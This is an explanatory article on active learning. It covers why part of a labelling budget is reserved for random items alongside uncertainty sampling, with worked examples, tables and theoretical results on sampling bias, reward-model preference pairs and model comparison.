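# Mixing random sampling into uncertainty-based selection of items to label

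## What does it mean to reserve part of a label budget for random items?

Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose which examples people should label. It exists because labels often take much more time or money to get than raw data. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking the individual sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. Probably the most common method is uncertainty sampling, in which people label the items for which the current model's predictions are least certain.

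A more cautious version of uncertainty sampling uses only part of the label budget on items the model is uncertain about and the rest on items drawn uniformly at random. The fraction used on random items is called the random share, α. At α = 0 the method is plain uncertainty sampling, and at α = 1 it is plain random sampling.

### The labelling loop

The unlabelled items on offer form the pool. The label budget, n, is the number of labels that somebody can afford to buy. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced uncertainty sampling as a loop, and people still run it in much the same form:

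1. Train a first model on a handful of labelled items.
2. Apply the model to every item in the pool and compute an uncertainty score for each, a number that is high where the model is unsure.
3. Have people label the k items with the highest scores.
4. Retrain the model on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 is top-k selection. Chance plays no part in it.

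Lewis and Gale tried the loop on a pool of 319,463 news agency headlines, training classifiers to recognise ten rare topics. The most common topic covered about one headline in 200. Their classifier output a probability that a headline belonged to the topic, and the loop picked headlines with probabilities near 0.5, four at a time. Each run started from three positive examples and ended with 999 labels. Random sampling usually needed 100,000 labels or more to do as well, and in some cases 500 times as many as uncertainty sampling.

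That figure isn't typical. Random sampling works very poorly for rare topics. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a topic, 500 random labels will usually include no examples of it. On six of the ten topics, training on the 999 chosen labels also worked better than training on the full set of 319,463, which Lewis and Gale attributed to their training procedure making poor use of large samples. Gains are smaller on balanced data. In an example from Settles, a classifier that separates baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling.

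Lewis and Gale also left open the problem of when to stop labelling. That decision requires an estimate of how good the classifier currently is, and they had no way to get one from a non-random sample.

### Uncertainty scores

Most scores start from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels of an item. Three are common:

- Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of label i. It is highest when all the labels are equally likely.
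- The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Here a small number means an unsure model, so the loop picks the smallest margins.
- Ensemble disagreement takes several models trained on the same labels, lets each vote for a label, and measures how split the vote is, for instance by the entropy of the vote shares.

Suppose a model gives an item's three possible labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58, and the margin is 0.1. If five models split three to two on the item, their vote entropy is 0.97 bits. A second item, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, has an entropy of 0.57 bits and a margin of 0.85. If all five models vote the same way on it, their vote entropy is zero. All three scores would select the first item for labeling before the second.

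### Reward models and preference pairs

Developers of language models buy human judgements to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The judgements usually come as preference pairs, in which a labeller sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe the pool of items to label as a set of triplets, each made of a prompt and two candidate responses. The responses may come from one language model under different settings or from two different models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable people may disagree.

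The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The chance that a labeller prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression (a standard way of fitting yes-or-no outcomes) on differences in reward.

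A pair has only two possible labels, so entropy and margin rank pairs in the same order. The most uncertain pairs are near-ties, where the predicted chance of either label is close to 0.5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists picking these pairs as one common way to collect preference data. Zhao and Jun defend this choice, arguing that a reward model has to get the order of the two responses right, so a pair whose order is already clear isn't worth a label, even if the exact size of the gap is still uncertain.

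Labels on very similar responses tend to be noisy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes. A high uncertainty score may mean that the model can learn a lot from a pair, or that the two responses are about equally good and the labeller's choice between them is close to random. Entropy can't distinguish these cases, but ensemble disagreement sometimes can. If five models all output 0.51 for the same response, the entropy is close to its maximum even though the vote is unanimous.

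### Three ways to mix

Suppose a team has a pool of 100,000 preference pairs and money for 1,000 labels. It uses a rough reward model, trained on earlier data, to score every pair once for uncertainty. Top-k selection would send the 1,000 most uncertain pairs to the labellers, and the other 99,000 would have no chance of being labelled. This would cause sampling bias, meaning that the labelled set would differ systematically from the pool. The team instead reserves a fraction α = 0.2 of its budget for random pairs, so it labels 200 random pairs and 800 of the most uncertain ones.

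The simplest way to reserve part of the budget is to split the batch. The team draws αn pairs at random from the whole pool, then takes the (1−α)n highest-scored pairs that remain. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) describes a general form of this split, in which several selection strategies each fill part of a batch. The strategy with the largest part picks first, and the others skip whatever it has taken. In a test on small images, with eight strategies and 500 labels a round, about 3 of the 500 items were chosen by more than one strategy. The team would also see little overlap, since on average fewer than two of the 200 random pairs will come from the top 800.

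The team draws the 200 random pairs first, which takes no extra work and makes them a true random sample of all 100,000 pairs. If it selected the 800 most uncertain pairs first, the random draw would come from a pool that no longer contained them.

The split batch gives every pair a known inclusion probability, meaning the chance that the selection rule gave it of getting a label. A pair in the top 800 is certain to get one. A pair ranked below 1,000 can only get in through the random draw, with a chance of 200 in 100,000, or 1 in 500. (The few pairs ranked between 801 and 1,000 fall somewhere in between, because they move up when the random draw happens to take pairs above them.)

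The second way is to flip a weighted coin for each label. With probability α the next label goes to a random item, and otherwise it goes to the item with the highest score. This method, called epsilon-greedy exploration in reinforcement learning, suits a loop that retrains after every label. *Exponentiated Gradient Exploration for Active Learning* (2014) adds such a coin flip to any existing active learning method. Berberidis and Giannakis (2017), in *Data-adaptive Active Sampling for Efficient Graph-Cognizant Classification*, let the random probability shrink towards zero as labels come in. They reason that an early model is probably far from the truth, and so a poor guide to which labels would improve it.

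Coin flips would give the team about 200 random labels, typically within 13 either way. Otherwise, the method differs little from the split batch unless the model is updated between flips, which changes the scores. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) similarly notes that when the scores come from a fixed model, the coin-flip rule is equivalent to starting with a larger random set and then choosing by score.

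The third way doesn't divide the labels into two kinds at all. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own probability, an average of an uncertainty-based rule and a uniform one:

$$\pi(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_u(x) + \alpha\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

Here N is the size of the pool, and $\pi_u(x)$ is the uncertainty score, scaled so that the expected number of labels is n. Each item then gets a label with probability $\pi(x)$, independently of the others.

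Zrnic and Candès score items with two possible labels by twice the smaller of the two probabilities, so an exact tie scores 1. Suppose the average score in the team's pool is 0.4. The table gives the chance that each of three pairs is labeled, with and without the uniform part.

| Gap in reward | Uncertainty score | Chance at α = 0 | Chance at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.24% | 0.39% |
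| 10 | 0.00009 | about 1 in 440,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The near-tie's chance of being labeled drops only slightly, while the pair on which the model is extremely confident goes from practically no chance to a small but real one. No pair's chance can fall below αn/N, which is 1 in 500 here. This minimum is the probability floor, p_min. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) likewise explains that mixing in a uniform rule raises the smallest probabilities, so a small part of the population is less likely to go effectively unsampled.

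Not every rule that uses chance gives each item a fixed minimum probability of being labeled. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Raj and Bach, 2021) also replaces top-k selection with a probability, which falls as an item gets further from the model's decision boundary. This probability never reaches zero, but it keeps shrinking as the model's confidence grows, so a confident mistake could wait a very long time for a label. A mix of the two rules can also lack a minimum, depending on how they are averaged. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) considers a geometric mix as well as the ordinary average. The geometric mix multiplies powers of the two probabilities, so an item with an uncertainty score of exactly zero still has no chance of being labeled at any α below 1.

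The averaged rule has its own drawbacks. The number of labels is random, averaging 1,000 for the team and usually falling within about 30 of that. The rule also doesn't produce a separate set of 200 random labels. Each item has its own probability of being selected, so using the labels to describe the whole pool requires giving each one an importance weight proportional to one over that probability.

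If the team scores the pool only once, it can work out each item's inclusion probability under all three methods. Retraining makes this harder. The second round's scores depend on which labels the first round collected, so a pair's overall chance of selection depends on models that the team never trained. The team can still know the chance that applied at each step, given everything before it. Zrnic and Candès use this stepwise chance when they retrain: they go through the items one at a time and compute each item's probability from the model as it stood when that item came up. The same approach works for the coin flip if the team records the size of the remaining pool and the top-scored item at every draw. For the random part of a split batch, the team only needs to tag each label with the part it came from.

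### In what sense this is insurance

People who recommend a random share often think of it as a kind of insurance, giving up a known number of labels to limit a loss of unknown size. The team gives up 200 labels that it could have used on the next 200 most uncertain pairs.

Choosing items by uncertainty can waste labels if the uncertainty scores are bad. Li and colleagues show this with survey data used to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. They trained the predictive model on a small dataset so that its uncertainty estimates would be poor. Choosing respondents by uncertainty then gave a smaller effective sample size than choosing them uniformly. (Effective sample size is the number of uniformly random labels that would give the same precision.) The size of the loss in a new case is hard to know beforehand because it depends on how often the model is confidently wrong, and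 measuring that requires labels on items where the model is confident.

Unlike an insurance premium, which is normally gone once paid, the 200 random labels still train the reward model. Reserving them sacrifices only the additional improvement that labeling 200 more uncertain pairs would have produced. If the uncertainty scores are bad enough, the random labels improve the model more than those pairs would have.

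There is no standard share of the budget to reserve for random items. Lu, Li and Lin, in *A More Robust Baseline for Active Learning*, tested a random share of a tenth. Zrnic and Candès tune the random share, α, on earlier labelled data if they have any, and set it to a half by default when they retrain the model during labelling.

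## What can go wrong when only uncertain items are labelled?

A model trained on a few labels can be confidently wrong about part of the pool, and uncertainty sampling may then never buy the labels that would correct it. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, explain this with photographs of birds. Most water birds in their example appear in front of water, and most land birds in front of land. The failure takes four steps:

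1. People label a few photographs, nearly all of them typical. The background is easier to learn than the shape of the bird, so the first model relies on the background.
2. The model classifies a water bird standing on land as a land bird, with high confidence.
3. The photograph therefore gets a low uncertainty score, and top-k selection passes over it.
4. The next model trains without that label and repeats the mistake.

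A larger budget doesn't necessarily help, because the extra labels also go to the photographs with the highest scores. Test results may not reveal the problem, since the model does well on typical photographs. *D-CALM* (2023) warns of the same loop and notes that choosing the top items in large batches can make it worse. In the extreme case, selection neglects a whole class or a cluster within one, which researchers in text classification call the missed cluster effect. *DEUCE* (2025) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Schütze and colleagues.

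### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which each item is a point on a line with a positive or negative label. The only classifiers allowed are thresholds, which label everything above a cut-off positive and everything below it negative. The data fall into four groups. Uncertainty sampling ends up at a threshold w in the middle of the third group, although a better threshold, w*, lies between the first and second groups.

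| Group, from the left | Share of the data | True label | Error added at w | Error added at w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | positive | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 45% | positive | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the loop starts by labelling ten random items. There is a 35% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. The first threshold then falls between those groups, inside group 3. The most uncertain item is the one nearest the threshold, so it also comes from group 3. Its label shifts the threshold slightly within the group, and the next item comes from there too. The threshold closes in on w, which has an error of 5%, twice that of w*. Group 2 never gets a label, because it lies well below the threshold and the model classifies all of it as negative with high confidence.

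Dasgupta and Hsu conclude that this kind of loop is not consistent. A learning method is statistically consistent if, as the number of labels grows without limit, its error approaches the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach. Here that lowest error is 2.5%, but uncertainty sampling stays at 5% however many labels it gets. In a finite pool the loop eventually runs out of items in group 3, but with 100,000 items that takes about 5,000 labels.

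These errors can't be detected from the labelled set alone. After ten random labels and 990 uncertain ones, group 3 makes up 99% of the labelled set but only 5% of the pool. The threshold w classifies all 1,000 labelled items correctly but misclassifies one in twenty items in the pool. Dasgupta and Hsu call sampling bias the most fundamental challenge in active learning, and they expect it to be worse in high dimensions, where a neglected group is easier to miss.

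One way to avoid this problem is to keep every classifier that fits the labels so far, instead of judging confidence by a single fitted model. Dasgupta describes such methods in *Two faces of active learning*. After the ten random labels, every threshold between groups 1 and 4 is still possible. Some of these thresholds classify group 2 as positive and others as negative, so the method selects items from that group for labelling. However, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) point out in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* that such methods typically have to list all the candidate classifiers, which is rarely feasible.

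Random labels are a less demanding remedy, but in this example their timing matters. Suppose the loop has already settled near w, and a fifth of its next 1,000 labels then go to random items. About ten of those 200 items will come from group 2, and w gets them wrong. The other 800 labels come from group 3, and about half of them are negative. Because w* would classify those 400 or so items as positive, it looks far worse than w on the labelled set, and retraining on all the labels leaves the threshold where it was. On the 200 random labels alone, w makes about ten mistakes and w* about five. To see that w* is better, the team has to look at the random labels separately or use importance weights, for which Beygelzimer and colleagues proved consistency. If the 200 random labels had come first, the first threshold would usually have been close to w*, and the loop would have stayed there.

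### What uncertainty sampling optimises

Classification usually aims for a low error rate, also called zero-one loss because each item counts as 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Minimising it directly is too hard computationally, so training minimises a smoother substitute such as logistic loss, which also depends on how far off each prediction is. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, showed that choosing uncertain items effectively makes training minimise the error rate instead of the substitute.

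Their argument follows the change in the model when one labelled item, z, joins the training set. Retraining moves the model's parameters, θ, by a step that depends on the gradient of the loss on that item, $\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$. (The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves against it. "Preconditioned" means that a matrix rescales the step.) With random items, the average gradient is that of the substitute loss over the whole population. With uncertain items, it is

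$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(z,\theta)] = \eta\,\nabla Z_r(\theta),$$

where η is a positive number and $Z_r$ is the error rate over the whole population, smoothed so that items within a distance r of the decision boundary count partly as right and partly as wrong. Mussmann and Liang prove this for items arriving in a stream and for losses that are straight lines near the boundary. For logistic loss it holds with a small error.

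A small shift of the model's decision boundary changes its predictions only for the items right next to the boundary, which are the items that uncertainty sampling labels. Their labels show which small shift would reduce the number of mistakes, but they give no information about a distant group that the model misclassifies.

This explains why the result depends on the starting point. Logistic loss for a linear model has a single minimum, so training reaches it from any starting point, but the error rate can have several local minima. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, the error rate is 2.5% at w* and 5% at w, but 7.5% at any threshold between groups 2 and 3. A loop that starts at w and only moves to lower error rates can't get past those thresholds to reach w*.

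It also explains why the bias sometimes helps. Mussmann and Liang built a dataset from four clusters in which the error rate has four local minima, at about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Training on random items minimises logistic loss and ends with an error of about 20%. Uncertainty sampling, started from two labels, ended at any of the four minima, so it could halve that error or double it. They see the same effect in Lewis and Gale's headlines, where training on the chosen labels often gave a lower error than training on the full set.

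On real data the effect was more often harmful. Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling 2,860 times on 22 datasets, with random starting sets of 2 to 7,000 labels. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average final error than random sampling for most starting-set sizes. Larger starting sets reduced both the average error and the differences between runs. A starting set is in effect a share of random items labelled at the beginning, so this result favours labelling some random items early.

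The items a neural network selects may depend less on the starting set. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019) found that a neural text classifier's selections overlapped almost as much across different random starting sets as across repeated runs from the same set. Naive Bayes, an older method, sometimes selected very different items when the starting set changed.

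Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, extend the analysis to other uncertainty scores. If an item gets a label with probability U, then on average it moves the model by U times its usual gradient. Training on the chosen items therefore minimises a different loss, $\tilde{\ell}$, which they call the equivalent loss and define by

$$\nabla \tilde{\ell} = U\,\nabla \ell.$$

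A confident mistake has a large gradient but a small chance of being labelled. Suppose the loss is logistic and U is the smaller of the two predicted probabilities. If the model gives the true label a probability q below 0.5, the gradient with respect to the logit has size 1 − q, and the item's chance of being labelled is U = q. The table shows the product of the two. The last column adds a random share of 0.2, assuming that the average item has a 0.2 chance of being labelled.

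| Probability given to the true label | Pull of the label, if bought | Average pull at α = 0 | Average pull at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

At α = 0, when no items are sampled at random, the worst mistakes have the least influence on training. Adding random sampling gives every item at least a 4% chance of selection in this example, which keeps the average influence of those mistakes at about 0.04 or more.

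Liu and Li treat top-k selection as a cut-off that gives every item outside an uncertain band zero probability of being selected. The equivalent loss is then flat outside the band, so a confident mistake adds the same amount however bad it is, and no small change to the model reduces it. Some combinations of loss and uncertainty score avoid these problems. For example, a squared margin loss with a gently declining uncertainty score still gives an equivalent loss with a single minimum.

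The changed loss does the most damage when the model is too simple for the data. As long as every item has some chance of being labelled, the best prediction for each item is still its true probability, and a model flexible enough to fit every item separately could in principle predict all of these probabilities correctly. A more restricted model can fit some items better only by fitting others worse, and uncertainty sampling changes which items it fits worse. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) gives an example in which a biased sample makes a model of the wrong form generalise much worse but does not harm a model of the right form.

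*Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning* (2023) reports a simulation in which uncertainty sampling suffered even though the model's assumptions could be wrong for only a small part of the pool. The simulation selected 1,000 items from 201,000, and the true pattern could depart from the model's assumptions on just 1,000 of them. Uncertainty sampling did well when there was no departure, but it got worse quickly as the departure grew and eventually did worse than random sampling.

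### Confident mistakes in practice

Uncertainty scores help to find errors, but labelling only the least confident predictions can miss most of them. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that judge whether a news article is positive, neutral or negative about a given person or organisation. On four collections, the least confident tenth of predictions had an error rate 2.1 to 4.4 times the overall rate, but contained only 21% to 44% of all the errors.

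Current language models also make mistakes that uncertainty scores barely detect. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked models about terms that a document defines in its own way. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached list. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions on invented vocabularies wrong. Wu and Xiao then sampled ten more answers to each question, with some randomness. On 93 of the 229, all ten repeated the same wrong answer, so a score based on disagreement between answers would rank these errors as the least uncertain.

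The results were worst for everyday words with a new meaning. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen correct one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for the model's stated confidence was 46%.

Uncertainty scores can also fail on kinds of items that the training data lacked. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) tested models that predict the formation energy of materials, including unfamiliar kinds such as fluorine compounds. For two types of model, random selection did as well as or better than choosing the most uncertain materials. Multiplying the uncertainty estimates by a correction factor made little difference, since it leaves their order unchanged.

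### What random labels can find

Suppose the model is confidently wrong about a region that makes up a fraction q of the pool. One random label misses the region with probability 1 − q, and m random labels all miss it with probability $(1-q)^m$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

The team from the earlier example, with 1,000 labels and α = 0.2, has m = 200.

| Region's share of the pool, q | Average hits in 200 labels | Chance of at least one hit | Random labels needed for a 95% chance |
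|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3/q because 0.05 is about $e^{-3}$. The size of the pool hardly matters as long as the random labels are a small part of it. The team would need to raise α to 0.3 for a 95% chance of finding a region of 1%, and would need three times its entire budget for the same chance of finding a region of 0.1%.

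A single hit may not be enough to correct the model, or even to make anyone suspicious. A 95% chance of at least five hits requires about 9/q random labels, or a little over 900 for a region of 1%. With 200 labels, the chance is only about 5%.

The regions that random labels tend to miss affect average accuracy least, since mistakes on 0.1% of the pool add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. Missing them still matters if these rare cases are important, such as a dangerous request to a chatbot or an early tumour on a scan.

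### What random labels cannot repair

For very rare cases, a targeted search may work better than random sampling. Chatterjee and colleagues compared random labelling with an order that gives priority to rare classes. On one collection, Slovenian news in which only about 1% of the test cases were negative, the priority order scored 6 to 8 points higher (out of 100, with all classes weighted equally) when 1% or 5% of the items were labelled. Random order scored higher at 2% and from 10% to 40%. The priority order also relied on labels that were already known, whereas a real project would first have to find the rare items.

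Random sampling can also label many items from a region without correcting the model's mistake there. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues tested this with 4,000 images of coloured digits. Colour was a good guide to the label in 90% of the images, and the relationship was reversed in the other 10%. They measured accuracy on whichever group of images the model handled worst. Selecting the images with the highest entropy reached 60% after about 350 labels, but random selection never reached that level. About nine in ten random labels support the colour rule. Entropy selection probably did better because the model was more likely to be uncertain about images in which colour and shape conflict. The best method chose whole data sources by their average uncertainty and needed only 67 labels to reach 60%.

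Noisy labels make a missed region harder to recognise. Suppose labellers make mistakes 10% of the time and the model is right everywhere except in a region containing 1% of the items. About 20 of the team's 200 random labels will contradict the model because the labeller made a mistake, and about two more because the model is wrong. Labels for preference pairs with a small gap in reward are even noisier.

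Collecting several labels for the same item reduces this noise, as Liu and Li note, but it leaves fewer labels for other items. It doesn't help when labellers share a misunderstanding. A labeller who reads one clause of a contract without its list of definitions would probably make the same mistake as Wu and Xiao's models, and labelling a randomly chosen item would then confirm the error.

Finally, random labels can only represent the pool they come from. Chatterjee and colleagues also labelled articles in order of date. Their classifier scored 49 out of 100 with the oldest 20% of a collection in Serbian, Bosnian, Croatian and Serbo-Croatian, compared with 75 with a random 20%. A team whose archive stopped at that date could label every item and still miss what later articles would have added. Changing α would not help until the team collected new items.

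## What can the random labels guarantee on their own?

When a team draws αn items at random from the whole pool, their labels form an ordinary random sample, even if the uncertainty scores are useless, because the scores play no part in the draw. The team can therefore set aside some of the random labels for testing, train one model on the remaining random labels and another on all the remaining labels, and keep the one that makes fewer mistakes on the test labels. If the uncertain items have done harm, the first model should win, and the team does about as well as it would have with a smaller budget spent entirely on random items.

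The held-out labels must come from the random share. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.2, the team might train on 100 of its 200 random pairs and hold out the other 100. The first model then learns from 100 labels and the second from 900.

Training one model on all the labels, without weights, carries no such guarantee. Training minimises the average loss over those labels, and at α = 0.2 four fifths of them come from uncertain items. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, 200 random labels alone would lead to the better threshold nearly nine times in ten, but adding 800 uncertain ones brings back the worse threshold. A bigger budget with the same α doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

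The labels from uncertainty-based selection are still worth keeping. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, found that the bias from choosing which items to label hurts simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks trained on little data. A model trained on all the labels may well be better than one trained only on the random labels, so it makes sense to train both.

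### What the fallback costs

A model's excess error is the gap between its error rate and the lowest rate that any model of its type can reach. With noisy labels, excess error often shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of random training labels. At that rate, training on αn random labels instead of n multiplies the excess error by 1/√α. For example, if 1,000 random labels would leave an excess error of 4 percentage points, 200 would leave about 8.9.

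The factor can be larger when labels are perfectly reliable. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of finding a cut-off on a line, where random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m, which makes the factor 1/α.

| Random share, α | Random labels out of 1,000 | Factor if errors shrink as 1/√m | Same, with half the random labels held out | Factor if errors shrink as 1/m |
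|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2 |

These factors compare the fallback model with one trained on 1,000 random labels. The difference only affects the team if the model trained on all the labels turns out to be worse.

There is a second cost, because the team may pick the wrong model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, puts a limit on it. On m held-out labels, the chance that one model's measured error rate is off by more than t is at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. For two models, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most $4e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2m)}$. At worst, the test flatters the worse model by t and marks down the better one by t, so with probability at least 1 − δ the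 wrong choice costs no more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

At δ = 0.05 this is about 0.21 for m = 200 and 0.066 for m = 2,000. Even if the team held out all 200 of its random pairs, leaving none to train the fallback, it could be sure only that it would lose at most 21 percentage points. That is close to useless for a reward model that is around 70% accurate, since guessing gets 50%.

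### Comparing the models on the same items

The real risk is usually much smaller than the bound. The bound allows for one measured error rate being too high while the other is too low, but both models are tested on the same items, so a batch of unusually hard pairs raises both measured rates.

Testing two models on the same held-out pairs can measure the difference in their accuracy more precisely than testing each on a separate set. Suppose that on 200 pairs model A is right 150 times (75%) and model B 140 times (70%), and that they give the same answer on 180 of the pairs. Each accuracy, taken separately, is uncertain by about 6 points, which is more than the difference between them. But only the 20 pairs on which the models disagree help to show which is more accurate. A is right on 15 of those and B on five, and a fair coin would give a split at least that favourable to A only about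 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is 5 points plus or minus 4.3. With two separate test sets of 200, it would be plus or minus 8.7.

The amount of disagreement between two models also limits how much the team can lose by choosing the worse one. If the models disagree on 10% of the pool, one can't be more than 10 points worse than the other. The team can count the disagreements across all 100,000 pairs without buying any labels.

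Labelling errors make the models harder to compare but don't favour either one, as long as the errors are unrelated to the models' answers. If labellers pick the wrong response 20% of the time, a true gap of 5 points in accuracy shows up as a gap of 3, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many labels as it would without errors.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, use a test that needs fewer labels. They first train several classifiers, then request labels for random items on which two of them disagree. With two possible labels, exactly one of the two classifiers is right on each such item, so every label helps compare them. They prove that, with high probability, the classifier selected through these pairwise comparisons has at most twice the error of the best candidate.

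The factor of two arises because a model with more than twice its rival's error must be wrong on more than two thirds of their disagreements. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that such a model gets at least half of m random disagreements right is at most $e^{-m/18}$. This bound falls just below 5% at m = 54. If the models disagree on 10% of the pool, collecting 54 disagreements by uniform sampling would take about 540 labels.

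The drawback is that the team must save part of its budget until both models exist. The team also can't use labels from the disagreements to measure how accurate either model is over the whole pool, because those labels leave out the items on which the models agree, where they may both be wrong.

### Active learners that are never much worse than passive ones

Learning from random labels alone is called passive learning. In a trivial sense, active learning is never worse, because an active learner can always ask for random labels and train on them, as *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) points out. This is the case α = 1, and it saves no labels, so theorists have looked for methods that save labels but are still never worse than passive learning.

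Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, starts from any passive training method and builds an active one around it. The simplest version, for labels without noise, works as follows:

1. Spend half the budget on random labels, and keep every classifier that fits all of them.
2. Go through further random items in order. If the remaining classifiers all agree on an item, record their answer for free. If they disagree, buy the label.
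3. Train on the items from step 2, using both the bought and the inferred labels.

People label only the disputed items, but the training set also includes the undisputed ones, so it is still a random sample of the pool. This avoids the problem with mixing labels without weights. Hanneke leaves the random labels from step 1 out of the final training set. Including them could save some labels, but the set would no longer be a proper random sample, which the proof needs to cover every passive method.

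Step 2 can greatly reduce the number of labels people have to provide. For a cut-off on a line and a budget of 1,000, the gap containing the cut-off after 500 random labels covers 0.4% of the pool on average. With a gap of that size, step 2 goes through about 31,000 items and needs people to label only about 125 of them.

The method can also do badly. Suppose the allowed classifiers are intervals, positive inside and negative outside, and the true interval is so narrow that no item falls in it. All 500 random labels are then negative. The classifiers consistent with those labels include a tiny interval around each unlabelled item, so they disagree about every unlabelled item. Under Hanneke's stopping rule, the final training set has only 125 items, compared with 1,000 under plain random sampling.

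Hanneke's second method handles this case. It uses a third of the label budget on random items and a third on selected items, which produces several candidate classifiers. It uses the last third to label items on which these classifiers disagree, then uses those labels to choose between them. Hanneke proves that if the labels are noise-free and the allowed classifiers have a finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexible they are as a group), this method beats any given passive method on all but trivial problems. But the proof concerns the number of labels needed as the target error shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't show that a team with 1,000 labels will do better than it would with a passive method.

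Algorithms that handle noisy labels came later. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) credits Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford with the first, A², whose error provably never shrinks much more slowly than that of passive learning. Hanneke later proved a stronger result in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, showing that the leading term in the formula for the number of labels needed is always strictly smaller for the best active learner than for passive learning. The ratio of the active term to the passive term is proportional to the error rate of the best available classifier, so the advantage is greatest when that classifier makes few mistakes.

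None of this is easy to apply to large neural networks. Hanneke avoids listing every remaining classifier by checking whether any allowed classifier fits a given set of labels, which is fast for some simple geometric classifiers. A large network can fit almost any set of labels, so networks that agree on 500 random items could still disagree about nearly everything else. Step 2 would then request a label for almost every item. Training two models and comparing them has weaker theoretical support, but it works with any kind of model.

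A team that wants to estimate an average over the pool, without training a model, can get a stronger guarantee. Li and colleagues adjust the mix of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling to the quality of the uncertainty scores, and their estimate is never worse than one from uniform sampling. The guarantee relies on importance weights as well as random draws.

### Measuring accuracy on the pool

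The second use of random labels is to measure how good a model is. If a model gets a fraction p of m held-out random items right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on the pool is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, 200 labels give an interval of about ±6.4 points and 1,000 give ±2.8. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels. Lewis and Gale had no such estimate when deciding whether to stop labelling.

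Finding a good model can take far fewer labels than confirming that it is good. Balcan and colleagues also illustrate this with intervals on a line. If no item is positive, a learner that starts by predicting "negative" everywhere is right before it has any labels. Confirming that its error is at most ε still takes on the order of 1/ε labels, since any small unlabelled stretch of the line might be positive. To confirm with 95% confidence that the error is at most 1%, 299 random labels without a mistake would be enough.

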